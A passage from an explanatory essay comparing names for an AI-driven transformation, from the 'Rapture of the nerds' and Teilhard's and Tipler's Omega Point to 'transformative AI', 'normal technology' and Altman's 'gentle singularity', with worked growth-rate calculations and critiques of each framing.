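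MacLeod may not have invented the phrase "the Rapture of the nerds". In the online conversation *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (Doctorow, Lebkowsky and Newcomb, 2012), the novelist Charles Stross wrote that MacLeod had picked it up elsewhere. Stross couldn't remember where, but promised to ask him again.

By 2008 "the rapture for nerds" had become "the rapture of the nerds". Canavan (2008) quotes Stross crediting MacLeod with the newer wording, which is closer to the religious phrase "the rapture of the Church" and makes the nerds the chosen people. Stross was complaining about other novelists, who used the singularity as "magic pixie dust that could do anything". That year the journalist John Horgan used MacLeod's original wording to criticize the forecast itself, which he called a religious vision and an escape from real problems such as poverty and climate change.

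Two books use the joke in their titles. Richard Dooling's *Rapture for the Geeks* (2008) is a rather alarmed non-fiction account of machines overtaking human intelligence, and it doesn't promise the rescue its title suggests. *The Rapture of the Nerds* (2012), by Cory Doctorow and Stross, is a comic novel. Newcomb (2012) opened the online conversation by summarizing its setting, an Earth whose billion or so inhabitants are mostly content, while the discontented have emigrated. This reverses the Christian story, since people leave by choice and those who stay behind are fine. Doctorow described the book's attitude as "measured ambivalence". Stross called himself "a skeptic, not a hater", and thought it would be "kind of cool" if everyone went off to "AI heaven" tomorrow.

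MacLeod returned to the image with less humour in *Newton's Wake* (2004). According to the reviewer coalescent, American military AIs make themselves superintelligent in the first minutes of a war, an event survivors call the "Hard Rapture". The AIs soon disappear, and the people left behind split over whether to reclaim the Earth and the uploaded souls or settle elsewhere.

### Omega Point

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist, gave the name "Omega Point" to the goal he believed evolution was moving towards. His superiors prevented him from publishing the idea, and *The Phenomenon of Man* came out only in 1955, the year he died. In his account, matter becomes more complex over time and consciousness grows with complexity. Life produced thought, human thought forms a layer around the planet, and the minds in that layer will finally converge. Teilhard identified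 the point of convergence with Christ, whom the Book of Revelation calls the Alpha and the Omega.

The novelist David Brin disliked the usual picture of the Omega Point, in which one great being absorbs everybody and thinks one thought at a time. Teilhard had also rejected that picture, holding that union makes people more distinct. A bigger difficulty is the assumption that evolution has a destination. Some lineages have become more complex, but most living things are still microbes.

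Frank Tipler, a mathematical physicist, turned the Omega Point into a claim about cosmology in *The Physics of Immortality* (1994). He supposed that the universe would stop expanding and collapse, and that life would by then have spread everywhere and learned to draw energy from the collapse. Computers could use that energy to run ever faster and to simulate everyone who has ever lived, which Tipler called the resurrection of the dead.

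The simulated people would have endless lives in a finite time. To see how, suppose that they think at a rate of 1/τ, where τ is the time left before the end. Between τ1 and τ2 they have

ln(τ1/τ2)

units of thought. From one year before the end to a tenth of a year, that is 2.3 units. From a tenth of a year to a hundredth it is another 2.3, and so on without limit, so nobody inside ever experiences the end. The final state of the collapse is also a singularity in the physicist's sense, which the technological singularity is not.

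In 1998 two teams of astronomers studying distant exploding stars found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. Tipler's Omega Point requires the universe to collapse, which continued acceleration would prevent. He has since argued that intelligent life would cancel the acceleration, but there is no independent evidence for this.

### Transcension and the Vastening

In the 1990s, Sandberg used "Transcension" for one of three things that people meant by the singularity, alongside the inflexion point of an S-curve and Vinge's prediction horizon. In a Transcension, people become something completely different and unknowable by enhancing their bodies and brains or by uploading (copying their minds into computers). Damien Broderick, who reported the scheme in Hanson's 1998 debate, pointed out that the prediction horizon only looks similar, because ignorance may prevent a forecaster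 from seeing past a date even if nothing transcendent happens after it.

Broderick also passed on "the Vastening", a name from the Australian transhumanist Mitchell Porter. It covers the most extreme possibilities, in which superintelligences engineer space and time, create new universes and rewrite the laws of physics. The word suggests an increase in scale and has no religious source, but it implies far more than "Transcension" does, since a mind could pass beyond human understanding without any change to the laws of physics.

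The futurist John Smart later gave "transcension" another meaning. In a 2012 paper, he proposed that advanced civilisations shrink into ever denser computers until they leave the visible universe, which would explain why astronomers haven't found any. The *Encyclopedia of Science Fiction* comes closer to the ordinary use when it describes the usual outcome of a singularity as a kind of "Transcendence stripped of mysticism".

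### One date, a saved group and nothing to do

Taken at face value, "Rapture" implies that the singularity comes at a single moment, that it saves a chosen group and abandons the rest, and that people can only wait for it. The other religious names differ on all three points.

The teaching of the Russian philosopher Nikolai Fedorov, who died in 1903, differs most from the Rapture. Fedorov, a devout Orthodox Christian, taught that humanity's common task was to raise all the dead by scientific means. According to Futurismic's *Singularity linkage*, Stross called this "Federov's Rapture", but it has hardly any of the Rapture's features.

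| Name | When | Who takes part | What people must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Christian Rapture | At any moment | Believers | Have faith |
| Fedorov's common task | No date | Everyone who has ever lived | Develop the science |
| Omega Point (Teilhard) | The distant future | All minds | Grow closer together |
| Omega Point (Tipler) | The end of the universe | Everyone who has ever lived | Spread through space |
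| Transcension | No date | Those who enhance or upload themselves | Not stated |
| The Rapture of the nerds | Soon | Enthusiasts | Wait |

The comparison with the Rapture is awkward when it comes to dates, because most preachers of the Rapture hold that nobody can know the day. Those who name one, as Harold Camping did for 21 May 2011, embarrass the others. Kurzweil's calculated date of 2045 therefore resembles the disreputable fringe of Rapture teaching more than the ordinary kind.

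The Rapture comparison better fits the wish to see the event in person. In a 2012 conversation among Doctorow and colleagues, one participant quoted Wired editor Kevin Kelly's remark that people who predict utopia always expect it before they die. Max More nearly fits this pattern. He wrote that he would be in his 80s or 90s by his predicted mid-century date, and that he hoped he was being too pessimistic. But in 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and found no tendency for forecasters to place it just within their own lifetimes, though more than a third placed it 15 to 25 years ahead.

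Some serious forecasts do have a chosen group. Gregory Benford expected that most of humanity would take no part in a singularity, and that the few who did would have to defend their bodies against everyone else's envy. But the religious picture divides people by what they believe, and no argument for the singularity supports that division. A superintelligence that cured ageing could cure sceptics too, and one that killed everybody would also kill the people who had predicted it.

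### Warnings from believers

Sandberg considered Transcension the most dangerous of his three versions because it was the most overwhelming. He had noticed that many discussions stopped once somebody said that nothing about the world after the singularity could be predicted, much as believers end an argument by invoking the will of God. He also thought that people who saw the event as destiny would feel helpless. Bostrom objected to unpredictability on the logical ground that nobody can steer towards an outcome they cannot foresee, while Sandberg was describing how the idea affects an audience, whether or not the conclusion follows.

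The comparison is a little unfair to theologians, who have argued about God's will for centuries. The idea also didn't stop everyone in Sandberg's own circle from asking questions. The selected posts of Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) open with Hal Finney's message asking whether people could understand posthumans. But the people on the Extropians list were enthusiasts with time to spare. Sandberg's worry seems more realistic for a casual listener, who has less reason to keep asking.

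In his 2002 exchange with Kurzweil, More called people who wait for others to bring about the singularity "Passive Singularitarians". He thought the idea could easily attract people who wanted to be saved, especially if they expected the singularity on a fixed date and as the inevitable result of other people's work. His evidence was anecdotal. He knew of people who hoped to live for centuries but apparently neither exercised nor ate well, because they counted on medicine to cure ageing in time. He also worried that Vinge's phrase "in the blink of an eye" came close to encouraging belief in a "Future Rapture". The phrase resembles one in Paul's first letter to the Corinthians, which has the dead rising "in the twinkling of an eye".

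Whether a singularitarian can be passive depends on the definition. Mark Potts coined "Singularitarian" in 1991 for anyone who believed in the concept of a singularity. In 2000 Yudkowsky redefined it as someone who works to bring a singularity about, and insisted that the event would be natural and non-mystical. Under Kurzweil's later definition, a singularitarian only has to understand the singularity and reflect on what it means for their own life. Active efforts are not necessarily useful, either. For example, a Facebook group called Singularity 2045 asked supporters to message friends or strangers at 8.45 p.m. on the first of every month, on the theory that greater awareness would make the singularity come sooner.

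Kurzweil replied to More that the longing for salvation need not be irrational. He suggested that people may have it "precisely to anticipate the Singularity", in which case irrational belief systems had hijacked the singularity rather than the other way round. This is ingenious but weak, because he did not explain how people thousands of years ago could have acquired a longing for an event in the twenty-first century. A more modest and stronger argument would be that people have always wanted to escape disease and death, religions promised it, and medicine has delivered part of it.

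Kurzweil said that he shared More's dislike of passivity, since technology could also go badly wrong. In the same reply, he called it essentially impossible to halt technological progress and compared obstacles to stones in a river. The two views are compatible if people can influence the direction of progress even though they can't stop it. However, a reader who remembers only the river image could easily use it as an excuse to do nothing.

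Brin, who contributed to the 1998 debate, placed Vinge's idea in a long line of hopes that he called "techno-transcendentalism". People had long sought a higher state through prayer, moral conduct or mental discipline, and in the twentieth century some sought it through knowledge and skill instead. His examples included Marxism, Freudian psychology, eugenics, nuclear power, space colonies and the encryption of every message on the internet. He observed that people with such hopes often feel contempt for the society around them.

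Brin then said he thought a singularity very likely, because "the alternative is simply too awful to accept". He argued that weapons of mass destruction were spreading so fast that humanity needed to become wiser quickly to survive. That may be a reason to want a singularity, but it doesn't make one more likely. His list is also weaker evidence than it looks, because he picked hopes that had disappointed people and left out fulfilled ones such as powered flight and vaccination.

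### "Basically a religious idea"

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist who developed the idea of smart contracts, was outside the movement but had friends in it. In a blog post he called the singularity incoherent and, "as the capitalization suggests, basically a religious idea". The capital letter is weak evidence for this, since English also capitalises the Industrial Revolution. Szabo's main objections were technical and did not depend on the comparison with religion. He argued that physical limits turn every exponential into an S-curve, that specialised machines will outcompete general ones, and that machines can't learn about most of the world without accurate simulations of it.

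Readers answered the first objection. One cited the physicist Seth Lloyd, who calculated that a kilogram of matter could perform at most about 5 × 10^50 operations per second. The best AI chips manage very roughly 10^15, which leaves room for nearly 120 doublings. A computer at Lloyd's limit would be as hot as a nuclear explosion, so engineers would have to stop well short of it, but computing power could still grow a long way before levelling off. Neither Szabo's objection nor this answer depends on the comparison with the Rapture.

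Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made a much more careful comparison in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He found that Moravec and Kurzweil shared a pattern with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses: dissatisfaction with the present world, the expectation of a perfect new one, and new bodies for its inhabitants. In the modern version, the new world is digital and people gain new bodies by uploading their minds. Geraci argued that popular science books shape how the public and governments see robotics, so their religious content should be open to debate. He did not conclude that the forecasts were false. His comparison fits authors who promise immortality, but it fits Good's argument and the recent growth models much less well because they include no new bodies or paradise.

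Hughes, in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, sees a similar continuity but does not find it embarrassing. He argues that the wish to transform human life is ancient, that before the Enlightenment people could express it only through religion and magic, and that afterwards they also pursued it through science. Some of those scientific projects worked, and average life expectancy worldwide has more than doubled since 1800.

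A resemblance to religion can help explain why people believe a forecast, but by itself it is not evidence that the forecast is wrong. Georges Lemaître, who proposed in 1931 that the universe began as a single "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest, and some physicists disliked his theory partly because it sounded like Genesis. The discovery of the cosmic background radiation in 1965 persuaded most of them that he was broadly right. Astronomers undermined Tipler's theory, which sounded even more religious, by measuring the expansion of the universe.

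The resemblance does affect how much weight to give to the believers' opinion. Suppose someone thinks a forecast has a 10 per cent chance of being right, and then learns that many well-informed people accept it. If such people would accept 80 per cent of true forecasts of this kind and 20 per cent of false ones, the chance rises to 31 per cent:

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.31

But if a longing for transcendence would make them accept 80 per cent of such forecasts whether true or false, their agreement is not evidence and the chance stays at 10 per cent. Exposing a religious motive can remove the 21 points that came from trusting the believers, but not the original 10, which never depended on their opinion.

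This gives critics a better argument than the insult does. People judge badly when a forecast promises that they won't die, and More's account of himself suggests how such a promise attracts them. He wrote that he had given up psychic phenomena and religion in his youth and, with "those paths to any form of transcendence closed", turned to science and technology. A forecast that appeals to a wish for transcendence should therefore meet a higher standard, with evidence that doesn't depend on the judgement of people who hope it is true. Measurements of the returns to AI research can meet that standard, because people who don't expect machines to save them can check these measurements.

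## "Transformative AI", "compressed century" and "normal technology"

Some names compare the expected change with earlier history instead of with physics or religion. One of the most widely used is "transformative AI". *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defined it as AI that brings about a change "comparable to (or more significant than)" the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution. At the time, Holden Karnofsky helped to run Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, which was about to make the risks of advanced AI a priority.

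### What counts as transformative

Karnofsky thought this definition left a lot to judgment, so he added a more detailed one. Under it, AI is transformative if it meets at least one of three conditions:

- AI systems can do all the necessary work of human scientists, without help, in developing a technology that then drives such a transition.
- AI systems can do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of the world's wages, for about what it would cost to employ people.
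- A technology built around AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes the main driver of such a transition.

Transformative AI does not require consciousness, emotions or a general resemblance to the human mind. An AI system that could only read scientific papers and design experiments would qualify if it sped up technology as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The same system would not count as "superintelligence" or as "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which means a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can.

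The definitions don't specify a speed either. Average output per person worldwide rose about fourteenfold between 1820 and 2018, an average of only 1.3 per cent a year. If "comparable" refers to the size of the change, two more centuries of growth at that rate would match the Industrial Revolution. If it refers to the jump in the growth rate, the economy would have to grow many times faster than it does now.

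As a grant-maker, Karnofsky had to compare very different causes, so he asked what the most significant developments in history were and whether anything in a given field could match them. He thought the answer was usually no, but he put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years, by 2036, at at least 10 per cent. The broad term helped him defend that estimate, since AI could become transformative in many ways that don't involve copying every function of the brain. He relied partly on long discussions with three young researchers, including Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic.

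Economists could use the term "transformative AI" because it concerns the economy and not the nature of minds, but they needed to define it in numbers. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, took it to mean AI that makes world output grow by 20 to 30 per cent a year. In 2025 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Anton Korinek and Ajay Agrawal set a lower threshold of productivity growth at three to five times its historical average, which is 3 to 5 per cent a year if productivity normally grows by 1 per cent.

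*Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* found a similar spread, with some writers using the term for changes like those electricity brought and others for a second Industrial Revolution. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) proposed three levels of transformation so that people can specify which they mean. Open Philanthropy meant a very large change, but Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, suspected that talk of a "4th industrial revolution" had led most readers to imagine something much smaller. He charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history, and the change that followed the first Industrial Revolution was far larger than the effects of the Black Death or the world wars. He added that the effects of AI need not arrive by 2036, as long as AI has more or less locked them in by then.

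Alignment Forum's *Transformative AI* explains that the term refers to effects on the world, whereas "AGI" refers to abilities. That is true of Karnofsky's short definition, but the condition about jobs in his detailed definition concerns only what AI systems can do. If AI could replace most workers but regulators kept it out of workplaces, it would meet the detailed definition and might never meet the short one.

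### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson's study of the world economy estimated how fast growth could become after another Industrial Revolution from how much it sped up in earlier ones. By his doubling times, growth was about 246 times faster under farming than under hunting, and 144 times faster under industry than under farming. He projected that the economy would double every nine to sixteen days in a further mode, by dividing the industrial doubling time of 6.3 years by each of these ratios.

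A doubling time of 6.3 years corresponds to growth of 11.6 per cent a year, which the world economy has never reached. Hanson's fitted curve eventually settles at that rate, but on that curve the shift to industry is still unfinished. World output grew fastest during the postwar boom, when it was doubling about every 15 years. Using 15 years instead of 6.3 in the calculation gives a next mode in which output doubles every three weeks to three months.

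The older figures are much weaker evidence. Nobody measured output in the hunting or farming eras, so economic historians estimate population from archaeological remains and scattered records. They assume that most people lived near subsistence, so output was roughly proportional to population. In 2020 the researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that these estimates are too unreliable to show whether growth came in separate modes or accelerated smoothly. The two patterns suggest different futures. If growth comes in modes, a long steady period can end in a jump, but if it accelerates smoothly, the slower growth of recent decades is a sign that the pattern has already broken.

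A further mode would have a new steady growth rate and would not reach infinity. Still, output that doubles every sixteen days grows more than seven-million-fold in a year, so such a mode would presumably reach physical limits quickly.

Faster growth need not make people better off. Early farmers multiplied faster than hunters, but their skeletons suggest that many were shorter and sicker. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson imagines an economy in which software copies of human brains do nearly all the work. Because companies can make more copies on demand, wages fall to about the cost of running a copy. Humans with investments become rich, while the rest depend on somebody else.

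### A century in a decade

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay, Amodei predicted that AI would let biologists and doctors make the next 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which he called the "compressed 21st century". He wrote "powerful AI" instead of "AGI", which he found imprecise and associated with hype and science fiction. He used "the Singularity" for the view, which he rejected, that superior intelligence would transform the world within seconds or days.

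Amodei rejected it because progress needs more than intelligence. Economists ask how much more a factory would produce if it had one more worker and the same machines. Amodei asked how much more progress extra intelligence would bring, and expected the answer to depend on what else was scarce. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, some data don't exist yet, and laws limit what researchers may do to people. He still thought a tenfold speed-up was realistic in biology, because a few broad discoveries, such as gene editing, drive much of its progress, and more talent could produce them faster.

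In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse argued that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade, in most fields and not only medicine. They estimated that human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year, while the effort that AI can supply has been growing more than 25-fold a year.

The difference between those rates is large enough to allow for ideas getting harder to find. In Charles Jones's model, steady progress requires steadily growing effort. If 4 per cent more effort each year sustains today's pace, ten times that pace requires about 48 per cent more each year, since 1.04^10 is 1.48. AI's effort has been growing much faster than that. The calculation holds only if AI can do the research that people now do and its effort keeps growing after that.

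To turn these names into growth rates, suppose that an ordinary year of progress raises output by 3 per cent. If N years' worth of progress happens in one calendar year, annual growth is 1.03^N − 1.

| Claim | Ordinary years in each year | Growth per year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent pace | 1 | 3% | 23 years |
| 50 years in 10 | 5 | 16% | 4.7 years |
| 100 years in 10 | 10 | 34% | 2.3 years |
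| 100 years in 5 | 20 | 81% | 14 months |
| Hanson's next mode, at three months | 94 | 1,500% | 3 months |

So even a century of progress in five years is much slower than the slowest version of Hanson's next mode. The table probably overstates what Amodei predicted, because medicine can progress very fast without total output growing at the same rate. Nobody can check either claim exactly, because nobody knows what would have happened in the twenty-first century without AI.

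"Compressed" suggests the same contents in a smaller space. The image is reassuring because it implies that AI brings only what people would have had anyway. It also implies that everything shrinks equally, but at ten times the usual pace, people and institutions would face 40 years of technical change within a single American presidential term. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that they would have less time to make decisions that were no easier. If the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis had shrunk in proportion, Kennedy would have had 31 hours.

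### The case for "normal technology"

In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI "normal technology", a name that implies no break with the past. They compare AI with electricity and the internet and expect its largest effects to take decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor begin by distinguishing inventing a technology from using it. Economists often divide the process into three stages, which are invention, innovation that produces useful goods, and diffusion, in which people adopt them. Narayanan and Kapoor split it into four. Researchers develop methods, such as language models, and companies turn these into products, such as coding tools. People then learn to use the products, and finally organisations, industries and laws change to suit them. Better models directly speed up only the first stage.

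Narayanan (2026) uses factories as his main example in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote he gave to machine-learning researchers in July. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine, which drove all the machines through gears and belts. Owners first tried replacing the engine with electric power, which didn't work well. The benefits came once they sent power wherever they needed it and rearranged the whole building around the assembly line, a change that took 40 years and also required new training, new ways of hiring and new labour laws.

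Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same of AI because the obstacles lie outside the technology, much like the brakes that Max More described. A new medicine can need 10 to 15 years of clinical trials, however clever its designer. Amodei answers that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and that a very effective one can be shown to work sooner. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's job. If AI did that third instantly, the job would go only one and a half times as fast, because somebody would still have to decide what to build and take responsibility for it.

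Reliability is another obstacle. An AI system that succeeds at 70 per cent of tasks is very useful if it always succeeds at the same ones, and much less useful if it might fail at any of them. Narayanan reports that over about two years the accuracy of leading systems rose sharply, while their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Prospect cites the older examples of hospital software for predicting sepsis, which often failed in real use, and self-driving cars, which took far longer than expected because so many unusual situations arise on the road.

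Both sides cite figures for how fast AI is spreading. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) calls AI's adoption unprecedented. It reports that 40 per cent of American employees said they used AI at work, twice the share of two years earlier, and that AI spread as far in two years as the internet did in about five. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, reply that "deployment is not diffusion". Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of its users used one on any given day. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, puts AI's share of American working hours at 0.5 to 3.5 per cent. Even if people got twice as much done in those hours, total output would rise by at most 3.5 per cent.

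These figures are from 2025 or earlier and would be higher now. They show that a technology can be widespread and still do little of the work, but not how long that will last. *The emerging AI 'revolution tranquille' in America* (2025) treats slow uptake by American firms as the start of an S-curve, so the fastest growth would still be ahead. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) concludes that the evidence on adoption and productivity is mixed.

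### Machines that rearrange the factory

The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that AI might do the adapting itself. A sufficiently capable AI system could learn on the job and fit itself to each organisation. Electric motors could not redesign factories, retrain workers or explain themselves to regulators, so their history would be a poor guide to such a system. AI might also improve its own technology, which no earlier technology could do. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 458*, writes that AI may soon be able to develop its own successor, which would "utterly transform the economy and the broader world".

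This reply is strong when the obstacle is a lack of skill or effort, but weak when someone has to give permission. An AI system can rewrite a hospital's software, but it can't vote to change the law on medical liability. AI could get round some of these obstacles if new companies, built around it from the start, took business from old ones that failed to adapt.

Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, answered the essay in July 2025 with *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor had said so little about recursive self-improvement, which he considered the central question. They replied that it would not lead to superintelligence, because better technical design can't remove external bottlenecks. They had also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting events such as elections. Alexander objected that there was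 no reason to expect evolution to have brought human forecasting close to the best possible. They answered that human ability depends less on biology than on training and tools, including AI. This makes the prediction harder to test, because improvements in AI also improve the forecasts of the humans it is compared with.

Other critics object to the word "normal" itself. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035, but denies that gradual effects would show AI to be continuous with earlier technologies. That objection is sound, because a technology can be abnormal in ways other than speed. *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer?* makes a similar point about an interview in which Narayanan seemed to imagine company heads leaving most of their big decisions to AI. It would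 be strange to call a machine that people consult like an oracle normal, even if it took decades to arrive.

### Whether "normal" is a forecast

Narayanan and Kapoor call their thesis "almost tautological". In its barest form, it holds that AI affects society only when people use it, and that this gives them many chances to influence the result. Hardly anyone would deny the first part, but a near-tautology can't establish that the process will take decades. That estimate depends on how well their comparison with electricity holds.

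Other precedents suggest different outcomes. According to the IMF (2025), steam was slow to raise productivity, while information technology did so sooner. Krugman adds that the productivity boom after the Second World War didn't come from radical new technologies, and that the computer boom of the 1990s faded disappointingly early. The Economist's *The AI boom* points out that the growth that came with steam was itself unprecedented. A forecaster in 1750 who treated the steam engine as normal technology would have extrapolated from thousands of years of farming and expected output to double in about nine centuries.

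"Normal" therefore implies a forecast of gradual change, much as "explosion" implies one of sudden change, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue for theirs at length. They reject the comfort that the word also offers. They say that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable, and Thompson reports that they consider it normal for a new technology to create bubbles and powerful monopolies.

Narayanan now calls AI a transformative technology "on the scale of the industrial revolution", and expects it to reorganise work fundamentally within a couple of decades. He presumably means a similar upheaval in how people work, not another fourteenfold rise in output per person. That rise would require growth of 14 per cent a year over twenty years, or nearly 7 per cent a year over forty, which is still faster than the postwar boom. On either reading, AI could be both "normal" in his sense and "transformative"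 in Karnofsky's.

Narayanan and Kapoor's position on recursive self-improvement has shifted slightly. In the 2025 guide, they applied their framework even to AI that improves itself, and admitted only in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong in that case. In 2026, Narayanan opened his keynote by saying the framework is correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and named recursive self-improvement as a possible cause. He still thinks no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. His team has begun to test how close recursive self-improvement is by giving AI agents open-ended research problems that human researchers have solved but not yet published. In the first two cases, the agents did the engineering, but the original researchers rejected the results.

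The guide also suggests that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. That title would have removed the forecast and the false comfort, but the authors feared it wouldn't convey their opposition to treating AI as an exception to history. A review in Jotwell, a journal in which legal scholars recommend one another's work, predicts that "normal" will cause "constructive misinterpretation", and counts this among the merits of a good catchphrase. The phrase drew attention, but the authors have had to keep explaining that they are not sceptics about AI.

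## "The gentle singularity" and the claim that it has begun

"Normal technology" makes AI sound like earlier inventions. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, kept the idea of an enormous change but described it as calm. *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025), published on 10 June 2025, opens with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." A year later, Altman and Elon Musk were both saying that people already lived in the singularity.

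### What the adjective removes

Altman's opening sentence joins two images that don't fit together, because an aircraft that has taken off can land again, but nobody can return from beyond a black hole's event horizon. In the next sentence he plays down both images, writing that the world is so far "much less weird than it seems like it should be".

Altman's title combines a very large change with a mild experience of it. He expects superintelligence, "wildly abundant" intelligence and energy in the 2030s, and perhaps a year in which people solve high-energy physics followed by one in which they start to colonize space. He also expects that people will still "swim in lakes" and that living through the change will probably feel "impressive but manageable". Vinge used "singularity" for a change that people could not follow. In Altman's version they follow it easily, because they soon take each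 wonder for granted and ask for the next. A change that people can follow is very fast technical progress, and it doesn't need a name from the physics of black holes.

Like "soft", "gentle" can mean gradual, as in a gentle slope, or harmless, as in a gentle nurse. Altman argues mainly that the singularity is gradual, but his title suggests both meanings. A newsletter post, *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, points out that the persuasion begins with the title, which makes the effects of superintelligence sound manageable "and even mundane".

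The essay does mention harms. Altman expects "whole classes of jobs" to disappear, and warns that a small fault in the goals of a system used by hundreds of millions of people can do great damage. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) reports that nearly 600,000 people read the essay, but unfairly summarises it as saying that AI is "all upside". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a better objection in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*. He thinks Altman is trying to convince readers that everything will be fine when, by default, it won't be. Altman says a good outcome depends on first getting AI systems to pursue what people really want, but he doesn't show that anyone can do this. He ends the essay with the wish "May we scale smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully through superintelligence."

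### A larva or a set of parts

Altman is more careful about self-improvement. He says that AI tools help researchers build better AI, concedes that this falls short of a system that rewrites its own code without human involvement, and calls the process "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". *Past the event horizon?* (Kahn, 2025) took the event horizon to be the point at which AI begins to improve itself, but Altman's essay never defines the term.

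"Larval" also implies a particular adult form, which a larva reaches if it finds food and nothing eats it. The mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, accepts that machines can improve parts of their own machinery. For example, AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, proposes and tests changes to algorithms, including some that its developers use to train its underlying language model. But he compares today's AI systems to the components of a living cell. Chemists have made many of these components but still can't get them to keep one another going, and on this view AI systems may likewise never form a self-sustaining whole.

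The comparison is too strict in one respect. A cell has to work without a chemist, but AI research can speed up with people still involved, provided that machines take over more of the work. Altman can fairly say that AI has begun to help with AI research, but calling that help "larval" does not show that it will develop into full recursive self-improvement.

### How smooth it feels from inside

Altman's main defence of "gentle" is that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards, but it's one smooth curve". He is right about exponentials. One measure of AI progress is the length of task that an AI agent completes at least half the time, where length is the time a human expert would need. According to Shivam's *AI singularity explained*, this length rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to roughly twelve hours by early 2026, which means it doubled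 about every three months. At that pace it grows sixteenfold in a year. If its value today is 1, the next year adds 15, while the past year added 15/16. The curve is therefore sixteen times as steep over the next year as over the past year, and the same would be true from any other date.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth uses the same fact against the claim that the singularity has begun. In Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, he warns against treating the apparent steepness as a sign of a critical point, because it is "just a property of wherever you are on an exponential curve". Someone in 2024, when the figure was four minutes, would have seen the same steepness ahead. The argument that the change is gentle therefore gives no way to date it, and Altman needs other evidence that "the takeoff has started".

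Elsewhere in the essay, Altman suggests that AI might let researchers do a decade's work in a year, "or a month". If progress first runs at ten times its old rate and then at 120 times, its percentage rate is rising, as in hyperbolic growth, rather than constant, as in exponential growth. Like an exponential, a hyperbola is one smooth curve until the date at which it reaches infinity, so a smooth curve can still include a very abrupt change.

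The event horizon fits Altman's "gentle singularity" better at first, because a traveller could cross the horizon of the giant black hole in the galaxy M87 without noticing anything special. But she would reach the centre about twelve hours later, and gravity would tear her apart on the way, which is the opposite of what Altman predicts.

### The declarations of 2026

Musk, who runs Tesla and the AI company xAI, used the image of the event horizon before Altman. Klainerman quotes him as writing in February 2025, "We are on the event horizon of the singularity." On 4 January 2026 he posted on X, "We have entered the Singularity." Electrek (2026) adds that he called 2026 "the year of the Singularity", and that he had earlier predicted human-level AI by 2025 and then moved the date to 2026.

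Musk explained his claim on a podcast that week, calling the singularity "a point of no return, similar to an event horizon" and linking it to an age of abundance (LaPresse, 2026). By 31 January he was more modest. Commenting on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, he wrote, "Just the very early stages of the singularity." He added that people were using much less than a billionth of the Sun's power (Fortune, 2026). At 3 per cent annual growth, energy use would take about a thousand years to reach the Sun's full output, so "early stages" on that scale could last a very long time.

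Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, closed a Google conference on 19 May with "We're at the foothills of the singularity." Some reports give 20 May, perhaps because he returned to the subject in an interview that day (Telecom Live, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis' remarks on AI at I/O*, 2026). A few hours after the speech, he told Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'*, that he took "singularity" to mean "the era that we're in". That doesn't quite match his image, because foothills come before the mountain. In June, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he said that people would realise in ten years that they had been standing in the foothills. He seems to mean the approach to human-level AI, which he expects to have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution and to arrive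 ten times faster. His image also leaves open the possibility of turning back, which Musk's "point of no return" rules out.

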